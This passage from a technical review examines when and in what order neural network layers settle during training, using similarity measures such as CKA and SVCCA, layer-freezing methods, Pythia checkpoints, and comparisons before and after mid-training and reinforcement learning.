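Sharon and Dar also counted how many separate regions the probes divided each plane into. In the vision transformer, and in ResNet-18 trained on house numbers, the count rose in the middle and upper layers while the network memorised unusual images, then levelled off. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count hardly changed.

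### Resetting layers after a second task

An experiment that changes the weights can show whether a layer's learning matters, which a similarity score can't. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) used both methods to study catastrophic forgetting, the loss of accuracy on an earlier task when a network trains on a new one. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each and trained three types of convolutional network on one task and then the other. The tasks shared all layers except the output layer.

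CKA between the activations before and after the second task stayed high in the lower layers and fell considerably in the higher ones. Changes inherited from the layers below would produce this pattern, so Ramasesh and colleagues tested the layers in two other ways. First, they froze a block of layers, starting from the lowest, while the network learned the second task. Freezing the lowest few layers had little effect on the network's accuracy.

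Then they reset some layers of the network that had learned both tasks to their weights from the end of training on the first task. Resetting the highest layers restored much more accuracy on the first task than resetting the same number of the lowest layers.

The reset is the stronger evidence because it shows that the upper layers' own weights had changed in a way that mattered, which inheritance can't explain. If the lower layers had changed in an important way, the old upper layers would have received unfamiliar activations and worked poorly. Since accuracy improved, the lower layers' output must have stayed fairly compatible with the old upper layers.

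The networks had already trained on similar photographs, so their lower layers may have needed little change. The experiment therefore shows that lower layers can be reused, but not that they settle first when training starts from random weights. Ramasesh and colleagues found the same pattern when the classes stayed the same but the kinds of images within each class changed.

They also tested two common remedies for forgetting, mixing old training examples into the new task and penalising changes to weights. Both worked mainly by keeping the higher layers' representations stable. But another method, which makes the weight changes for different tasks orthogonal, can work despite arbitrarily large changes in the higher layers. A low CKA score after a second task therefore doesn't always mean the network has forgotten the first.

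### Deciding when to freeze

Adaptive freezing methods extend the 2017 idea of freeze training by deciding during training when to freeze each layer. They are a practical test of bottom-up convergence, because freezing a layer before it has converged should reduce accuracy.

*AutoFreeze* was designed for fine-tuning BERT. Its SVCCA curves on film reviews and news articles showed the lowest five blocks reaching high similarity to their final state within the first of four epochs. Since these curves require the final model, the method itself uses gradients. It adds up each layer's gradients between regular checks and calculates

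η = | ‖Δ_previous‖ − ‖Δ_current‖ | / ‖Δ_previous‖

where Δ is the accumulated gradient and ‖Δ‖ is its length. A layer freezes when η is in the lower half of the active layers and every layer below is already frozen. On the two datasets, this rule closely matched an ideal schedule that froze each layer once its SVCCA score passed 0.9.

The agreement is useful, but η doesn't measure whether a layer has stopped learning. If the accumulated gradient has length 5 at both checks, η is 0, even though the layer is still moving quickly. If the length falls from 0.2 to 0.1, η is 0.5, even though the layer has almost stopped.

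On a single GPU, freezing made fine-tuning 1.55 to 2.05 times as fast across the main tasks, with accuracy losses of about 0.1 percentage points or less. Storing the frozen layers' outputs instead of recomputing them raised the best speedup to 2.55 times. On three smaller tasks, the trade-off was less favourable.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | Lowest nine blocks frozen from the start | AutoFreeze |
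|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting paraphrases | 87.0 | 76.5 (2.0 times as fast) | 86.3 (1.2 times) |
| Sentiment | 92.5 | 91.5 (1.9 times) | 91.6 (1.5 times) |
| Grammatical acceptability | 56.7 | 51.5 (2.1 times) | 56.1 (1.7 times) |

The first two rows give accuracy and the last gives a correlation, multiplied by 100. Adaptive timing helped a great deal with paraphrases but hardly at all with sentiment, where simply freezing nine blocks was faster and almost as accurate.

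*Egeria* also applies adaptive freezing to training from scratch. It compares the network with a compressed copy of a recent checkpoint, using tables of similarities between inputs, much as CKA does. When the difference stops changing for long enough, Egeria freezes the lowest group of layers still being trained. It reached the target accuracy 19% to 43% faster than ordinary training on seven vision and language models. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the gain was 28%, and AutoFreeze lost 1.5 points of accuracy at the same speed. *Egeria* made that comparison with its own adaptation of AutoFreeze for image networks.

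The Egeria paper first plots projection-weighted CCA over the training of a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The lowest group of layers was stable from about epoch 50 to 90, but it moved closer to its final state when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, and again at epoch 150. A flat convergence curve may therefore mean only that a layer has converged as far as it can at the current learning rate. For this reason, Egeria unfreezes all layers after the learning rate drops tenfold.

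The success of these methods is weaker evidence for a bottom-up order than it seems, because the methods impose that order. Freezing layers shortens the backward pass only if it starts from the bottom, so both methods consider freezing only the lowest layers still being trained. The Egeria paper also acknowledges that individual layers near the input sometimes converge out of order, and the method freezes layers in groups partly to avoid this. In the paper's ImageNet run, most of the saving came late in training, when Egeria froze deeper layers, which have more weights.

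*Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) still depends on the same assumption. It argues for freezing on the grounds that lower layers learn simple features quickly, and adds that they have fewer parameters in convolutional networks. *TimelyFreeze* (2026), a method for models split across several processors, describes AutoFreeze's bottom-up order as an assumption and compares AutoFreeze with APF, which can freeze individual weights anywhere in the network and in any order. APF divides the size of a weight's average update by the average size of its updates. A weight that keeps moving in one direction scores 1, while one that moves back and forth without progress scores near 0 and freezes. This score is a better sign of settling than AutoFreeze's η. Recording which layers' weights froze first would test bottom-up convergence without using activations.

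### Equalising the size of the updates

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) is the most direct test of whether upper layers change more only because they receive larger updates. Billa fine-tuned 15 language models, with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared their activations before and after fine-tuning at seven depths. The main result is the slope of the Procrustes distance between the two sets of activations as depth increases. A slope of 0.3 means that the distance rises by 0.3 from input to output, on a scale where unrelated representations are about 1.41 apart.

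Under ordinary fine-tuning, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs, and CKA gave the same direction every time. The runs cover 38 combinations of model and training objective, each under five conditions. One condition froze the lower half of the network, and another gave lower layers smaller learning rates. Both favour a positive slope by design, so the 76 runs under them are weaker evidence. The slope was positive in 113 of the other 114 runs.

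Billa then rescaled the updates after every step so that each layer's weights changed by the same fraction, 0.1% of their size. The table gives the slopes for models fine-tuned on the same kind of word prediction they were originally trained on.

| Model | How attention and feed-forward parts connect | Ordinary updates | Equalised updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | One after the other | 0.27 | 0.24 |
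| OPT, 125 million | One after the other | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 medium | One after the other | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | In parallel | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Pythia, 160 million | In parallel | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Update size could account for the whole slope in Pythia, but it accounted for none of it in GPT-2 and OPT. This difference between the two designs didn't hold in larger models. With equalised updates, the slope was 0.27 for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and 0.10 for a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model.

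Billa interprets a surviving slope as evidence of structure in the representations themselves, but inheritance would also produce one. If every layer's weights change by the same fraction and the effects accumulate, the upper activations will change more, as in the 12-layer example. Pythia's flat slope is more informative because it shows that accumulation isn't inevitable. Some slopes became negative when the objective trained the model to distinguish between sentences. Billa attributes this to equalised updates amplifying noise in the lower layers, which normally receive almost no gradient from such objectives.

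These experiments all began with trained models and measured how much each layer changed, not when it stopped changing. A second paper, *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026), followed small transformers from random weights as they learned eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. It measured the effective number of directions in each layer's activations, which fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and later recovered. The fall began at the output and spread towards the input. It was largest in the layers nearest the output in all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa tested.

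This top-down pattern doesn't contradict bottom-up convergence, since the upper layers could be the first to change and the last to settle. A convergence curve could easily miss the early collapse because it shows only a layer's similarity to its final state, which can stay low while the layer loses and regains many directions.

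## Checkpoints of transformer language models (from 2024)

Billa could follow small transformers from random weights because they cost little to train. Few researchers can afford this with larger language models, so most rely on checkpoints that developers have released. Pythia's checkpoints are especially convenient because, as Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe, models of every size trained on the same text in the same order, in batches of about 2 million tokens. At any given step, the 70-million-parameter model has trained on the same data as the 2.8-billion-parameter one. A difference between their convergence curves therefore can't come from the data, though it can come from other settings that the developers varied with size.

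### Which tokens become rows

An image classifier usually gives one row of activations per image. A language model produces a separate activation vector for every token, so each row can represent a single token, the last token of a text, or an average over a whole text. This choice changes how much the extreme activations of first tokens influence the comparison, and it has other effects as well.

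In models that predict the next token, each token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones. Only the last token's vector can therefore reflect the whole text, but it may depend heavily on how the text ends. Averaging over tokens reduces this dependence but also hides much of the difference between tokens.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose part of a layer's activity is the same for every token in a text, perhaps because it encodes the topic, and varies between texts along ten directions with variance 1. The rest varies independently from token to token along ten other directions with variance 9. Between two checkpoints, the topic part stays the same while the token part changes completely.

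| Rows of the activation matrix | Variance of the token part | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| One per token | 9 | 0.01 |
| One per text, averaged over 100 tokens | 0.09 | 0.99 |

Averaging 100 independent values divides their variance by 100, and CKA squares the variances, so token-level variation contributes almost nothing to the score. Neighbouring tokens in real text aren't independent, which would weaken the effect. Still, a high score on averaged activations is poor evidence that the representations of individual tokens have stayed the same.

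### Which point in the layer

Each transformer block adds two updates to a shared signal, known as the residual stream. If x is the stream entering a block, then

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

where MLP is the feed-forward part. A researcher can compare the stream after each block or the updates themselves. The stream contains everything that earlier blocks have added, so it can look settled even when the latest block is still changing. Suppose earlier blocks supply ten directions with variance 9, all identical at two checkpoints, and the current block adds ten with variance 1 that are unrelated at the two. The CKA of the stream is 810/820, or 0.99, while the CKA of the update is about 0.

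Comparing updates also keeps one block's extreme activations from dominating the scores of all the blocks above it. Changes in lower blocks can still affect a block's score, because each block computes its updates from the residual stream it receives from them.

### Convergence curves for five sizes of Pythia

Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared the updates in Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, trained on the Pile text collection with near-duplicates removed. For each attention and feed-forward component, they computed linear CKA between the final checkpoint and the checkpoints at step 0, each power of two from 1 to 512, steps 1,000 and 3,000, and then roughly every 10,000 steps.

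The comparisons used the last batch of the training data as input. A batch contains 1,024 sequences of 2,049 tokens, and the paper defines a layer's activations with one row per token. If every token was kept, each activation matrix had about 2.1 million rows and at most 2,560 columns, so chance similarity from too few inputs would be negligible. Held-out text would have been slightly better, since the final checkpoint had just trained on this batch, but a single step at the end of a run probably made little difference.

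After 20% of training, the average CKA in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was about 0.8 for the feed-forward updates and 0.7 for the attention updates. In the two smallest models it was around 0.5. Larger models approached their final state sooner and with fewer reversals. Most layers of the 160-million-parameter model remained different from their final state for most of training.

At every model size, the earlier layers converged faster, as in the LSTM studies of 2018. The larger models had higher averages because more of their later layers also converged early. In the smaller models, the later layers reached their final state only towards the end of training.

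Pythia's learning rate followed a cosine schedule. After 20% of training, it was still about 90% of the way from its minimum to its maximum, so tiny training steps can't explain the largest model's high scores at that point.

The learning rate is a more serious problem for the comparison between sizes. The peak rate was 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.00016 for the largest, about six times lower. Smaller steps can make a representation more stable, so the larger models' steadier curves may be partly due to their lower learning rates rather than their size. Training two sizes at the same rate, or one size at several rates, would help separate the effects of size and learning rate.

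A layer's starting score may be well above zero, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the layer is halfway to its final state. The small models' slow approach to the final checkpoint may be partly due to their decline late in pretraining.

### Effective rank and early convergence

Diehl Martinez and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights that write each update to the residual stream. They measured the effective rank of each weight matrix, an estimate of how many directions it really uses. If σₖ are the matrix's singular values, then

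pₖ = σₖ / Σσ

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 6 and 2 give 1.75. To compare models of different widths, they divided the effective rank by the number of dimensions available, so 1.75 out of 2 becomes 0.88. They did the same for the gradients.

The larger models' weights used a slightly larger fraction of the available directions, and this fraction levelled off early. In the smaller models it kept falling throughout training, especially in the later layers. The larger models' gradients also covered a larger fraction of the available directions, except that the average for attention in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was lower than in smaller models. Diehl Martinez and colleagues attribute this lower average to the largest model's layers having already settled, since settled layers receive gradients along fewer directions.

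To test the link with convergence, they gave each layer yes-or-no labels for early convergence and high rank. A layer counted as converging early if its CKA reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training. Its weights counted as high-rank if they used at least 95% of the available directions at the end, and its gradients did if their rank reached 90% of the highest value for any layer. The table gives the Matthews correlation between early convergence and high rank, which is 1 if the two labels always agree and about 0 if they are unrelated.

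| Parameters | Layers | Attention weights | Attention gradients | Feed-forward weights | Feed-forward gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 160 million | 12 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 410 million | 24 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The correlations look strong for attention, but the smallest model has only six layers, so a single mismatched layer can lower its correlation from 1.00 to 0.63. Depth may also explain much of the pattern. Earlier layers converge sooner, and in small models the later layers lose rank, so convergence and effective rank could be correlated without either causing the other. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe the link as purely correlational and suggest raising a layer's effective rank to see whether the layer then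 converges faster.

### Comparing dictionaries of activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, tested the order of the layers in Pythia without using CKA. Their method describes a layer by a dictionary of its own activations, each labelled with the text and token that produced it. It builds the dictionary in one pass:

1. Take the next activation and find the dictionary entry that correlates with it most strongly.
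2. Subtract that entry's contribution and repeat with what is left, for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the squared error that remains is above a threshold, add the activation to the dictionary.

Two dictionaries can then be compared by their labels alone, even if the activations behind them have rotated. The score is the number of labels in both dictionaries divided by the number in at least one. If two dictionaries have 1,000 entries each and share 900, the score is 900/1,100, or 0.82.

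Leask and colleagues checked this score with the layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues used to argue for CKA. Among five separately trained copies of GPT-2 small, the score matched layers correctly 88% of the time, compared with 69% for CKA and 50% for SVCCA. In GPT-2 medium, the figures were 89%, 61% and 44%. This makes it a credible alternative, at least for comparing separate training runs.

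The checkpoint study used dictionaries built every 10,000 steps for all layers except the last in the 70-, 160- and 410-million-parameter Pythia models. During the last third of training, only the first two layers reached a score of 1 against the final checkpoint. At the second-to-last checkpoint, the score fell with each successive layer.

Both methods show earlier layers settling first, and Leask and colleagues present their result as a reproduction of the CKA finding. The studies' apparent conflict on timing may be due to model size. Diehl Martinez and colleagues report that nearly all layers of larger models stabilise within the first 20% of training, but their clearest example has 2.8 billion parameters, and the dictionary study stopped at 410 million. At the sizes both studies cover, CKA also showed that small models converge slowly.

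The dictionary score is also a stricter standard. An activation is either in the dictionary or not, so if its error is close to the threshold, a tiny change can add or remove it. Suppose tokens A and B have nearly identical activations and A comes first. At one checkpoint, A's error is just above the threshold, so A enters the dictionary and B is no longer needed. At the next, A's error is just below the threshold and B's is just above it, so B enters instead. The two dictionaries differ on both tokens, even though the layer has hardly changed and CKA would be close to 1.

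The two scores also treat scale differently. Doubling every activation would quadruple the error as Leask and colleagues define it, and would probably enlarge the dictionary, but it would not change CKA. A layer whose activations were still growing could therefore look settled in the CKA study but unfinished in the other.

The late convergence of the first two layers may partly reflect the learning rate. Two-thirds of the way through training, the rate had fallen three-quarters of the way from its maximum to its minimum.

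The studies support the same order but measure different degrees of similarity. The best way to compare their timing would be to run both methods on the same activations from the same checkpoints, including those of a larger model.

### Mid-training and fine-tuning

Language models now go through several training stages. After pretraining on general text, many developers add mid-training, which mixes in more specialised data such as code or mathematics. They may then fine-tune the model on a narrower task or apply reinforcement learning. The end of each stage is a natural checkpoint, and benchmarks show which abilities changed between checkpoints.

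Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, trained their own models with Pythia's architecture on 128 billion tokens. For some models, code made up 20% of the data from step 6,000 onwards. They then fine-tuned models trained with and without this code on 5,000 Python examples, and used CKA to compare their layers before and after fine-tuning.

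When the comparison inputs were programming problems, fine-tuning changed the final layer less in models that had already seen code. The pattern held for models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters, but was weaker when the inputs were ordinary web text. Liu and colleagues conclude that mid-training gives fine-tuning a better starting point. This is plausible, but the final layer may not have changed less overall, since some of the change may have happened before fine-tuning.

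After fine-tuning, models with and without mid-training were highly similar according to CKA, even though they didn't perform equally well. In the 70-million-parameter models, the loss on new Python code was 2.50 with mid-training and 2.66 without. This means that the model with mid-training gave the correct next token a probability about 16% higher, as a geometric average.

CKA can also fall a lot when a model gains an ability. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) pretrained four small transformers on Wikipedia text and fine-tuned them to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. They used CKA to compare the model after each epoch of fine-tuning with the pretrained model. The early layers remained stable, while CKA in the deeper layers dropped to between 0.25 and 0.49.

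To test whether this change was useful, they also trained versions with the transformer blocks frozen, so only the token embeddings and a simple output layer could learn. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Parameters in the transformer blocks | Random blocks, frozen | Pretrained blocks, frozen | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
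| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Changing the blocks clearly helped, particularly in the larger models. But the pretrained blocks already contained some of the relevant information, so the fall in CKA doesn't mean that fine-tuning created the ability from scratch. The deeper layers may have changed so much because the task required the model to mark the start and end of an answer instead of predicting the next word.

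### Reinforcement learning with almost no change in CKA

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found the most striking mismatch between CKA and ability. They put language models through mid-training on about 27 billion tokens, then reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training favours those that score well. They compared three models of about 8 billion parameters before and after each stage: Granite-3.3, LLaMA-3.1 and Nemotron-H, which combines attention with Mamba layers.

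The inputs were 200 texts each from Wikipedia, general web pages and a set of school mathematics questions. Activations were averaged over all the tokens in each text. CKA between the checkpoints at the end of mid-training and the end of reinforcement learning was above 0.998 in every layer, for all three models and all three kinds of text. The table compares the lowest CKA on the school mathematics questions with the change in accuracy on 200 harder mathematics problems, each attempted eight times.

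| Model | Stage | Lowest CKA across layers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | Mid-training | 0.63 | 16.9% | 75.5% |
| Granite-3.3 | Reinforcement learning | 0.9997 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | Mid-training | 0.78 | 2.6% | 43.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.9996 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | Mid-training | 0.41 | 66.6% | 61.6% |
| Nemotron-H | Reinforcement learning | 0.9993 | 61.6% | 83.0% |

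In Nemotron-H, the stage with the largest drop in CKA slightly reduced accuracy, while the stage with almost no change in CKA raised it by 21 points. So we can't infer from the size of a change in CKA how much a model's ability changed, or whether it improved.

Runwal and colleagues interpret the high scores as evidence that reinforcement learning preserves the geometry that mid-training created. The weight changes support this well. Mid-training changed Granite's weights by 17.5% of their overall size, while reinforcement learning changed them by 0.03% and left about 96% of individual weights within 1% of their previous values. With so little change, we would expect activations on a fixed text to be similar under almost any measure.

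Ordinary CKA can be high by chance with 200 inputs and thousands of neurons. But Nemotron-H's mid-training score fell to 0.41 on the same inputs, so CKA could still detect a large reorganisation. Repeating the calculation on random halves of the inputs hardly changed the scores.

A high CKA is much weaker evidence against changes in low-variance directions. Suppose one direction has variance 500 at both checkpoints, and another 100 directions have variance 1 and are completely replaced. CKA would be 250,000/250,100, or 0.9996, the same as LLaMA's lowest score, even though 17% of the layer's variance had changed. The weights changed so little that such a replacement is unlikely, but a few low-variance directions could still have changed considerably relative to their own size.

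The choice of inputs adds to the uncertainty. Averaging over tokens can hide changes that affect only particular positions, as in the example with topics. The mathematics inputs were questions, whereas the models write long solutions when they are tested. After mid-training, the median response was between 1,052 and 2,254 tokens long. Reinforcement learning could have changed how a model generates the next step halfway through a solution while barely affecting how it processes the question.

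A small change at each step can produce a large gain in accuracy, because errors accumulate. If a solution needs 50 correct steps, 98.3% accuracy per step gives a correct answer 43% of the time. Raising this to 99.1% gives a correct answer 65% of the time, about the improvement LLaMA made.

Other experiments by Runwal and colleagues confirm that small weight changes can have large effects. They moved the weights gradually from their values after mid-training to their values after reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose along the way. But when they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base Granite model, it changed the weights by a similar amount (0.04%) and improved benchmark scores far less. The effect depends on which weights change, in what direction and from what starting point, and a single similarity score can't measure any of these.

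Both readings are probably partly right. Reinforcement learning seems to have left the broad organisation of these layers intact, and CKA on averaged text couldn't show the small changes that made the models better at mathematics. A researcher could look for those changes by comparing the activations token by token while both models read the same worked solutions. Training a probe to predict whether a partial solution will succeed would then show whether the relevant information had changed, even if its variance was small.

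### Layer maps during pretraining

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used CKA to draw layer maps at three points in pretraining. They trained a 14-layer model with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They trained other versions first on artificial data, including formal logical derivations. They computed CKA on 15,000 held-out texts, with one row for the last token of each.

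At the earliest checkpoint, most pairs of layers were highly similar. Later similarity maps showed distinct blocks of layers, with high similarity within each block and lower similarity between blocks. Over the same period, average accuracy rose on 17 language tasks, such as manipulating strings, changing word forms and understanding a passage. Scores on a standard grammar test were less informative because they had largely levelled off within the first 10 to 25 billion tokens.

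The model that started with logical derivations developed the clearest blocks and finished training averaging 87.4% accuracy on the 17 tasks, compared with 77.3% for ordinary pretraining. Cheng and colleagues interpret the blocks as a more modular organisation. This is possible, but the same model's activations were concentrated in the fewest directions. A few strong directions passing through several layers could make those layers look alike, much as dominant images did in wide and deep image classifiers. Redrawing the maps without the largest components would test this explanation.

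The pruning experiment in the same paper is better evidence that the logic-trained model differed in a useful way. After Cheng and colleagues removed 40% of its weights, its accuracy fell by 14.4% in relative terms, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary model. But they removed individual weights throughout the network, so the result doesn't show that the layers within a block were redundant.

Like other layer maps of single checkpoints, these don't show when any layer settled. Each version was also trained in full only once. Shorter runs of 10 billion tokens each, from three different random starts, produced very similar maps, so the early pattern is more reliable than the later one.

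### A layout that forms before accuracy peaks

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* relies mainly on plots, not CKA, for evidence that representations in its city experiments stopped changing while accuracy was still rising.

Alongside the plots, a linear probe measured how well each city's coordinates could be recovered from a model learning to calculate angles between cities. The probe began to improve slightly before the model's answers did, which suggests that the model formed a partial map before it could use it well. Neither the probe nor the plots can show whether the rest of the representation had stopped changing, because the probe detects only coordinates and the plots show only a few directions. A CKA curve between checkpoints would cover more of the layer, but it would give most weight to the high-variance directions already visible in the plots.

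The same paper did use CKA to compare separately trained models, each of which had learned a single task, and tested whether the scores could predict a later change in ability. It then took a model trained on all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on one task involving 100 invented cities. When the single-task models for two tasks were more similar, fine-tuning on one of those tasks tended to give the model more help in using the new cities in the other. The relationship was noisy, and it is unclear why similarities between single-task models should predict how a model trained on all the tasks will learn.
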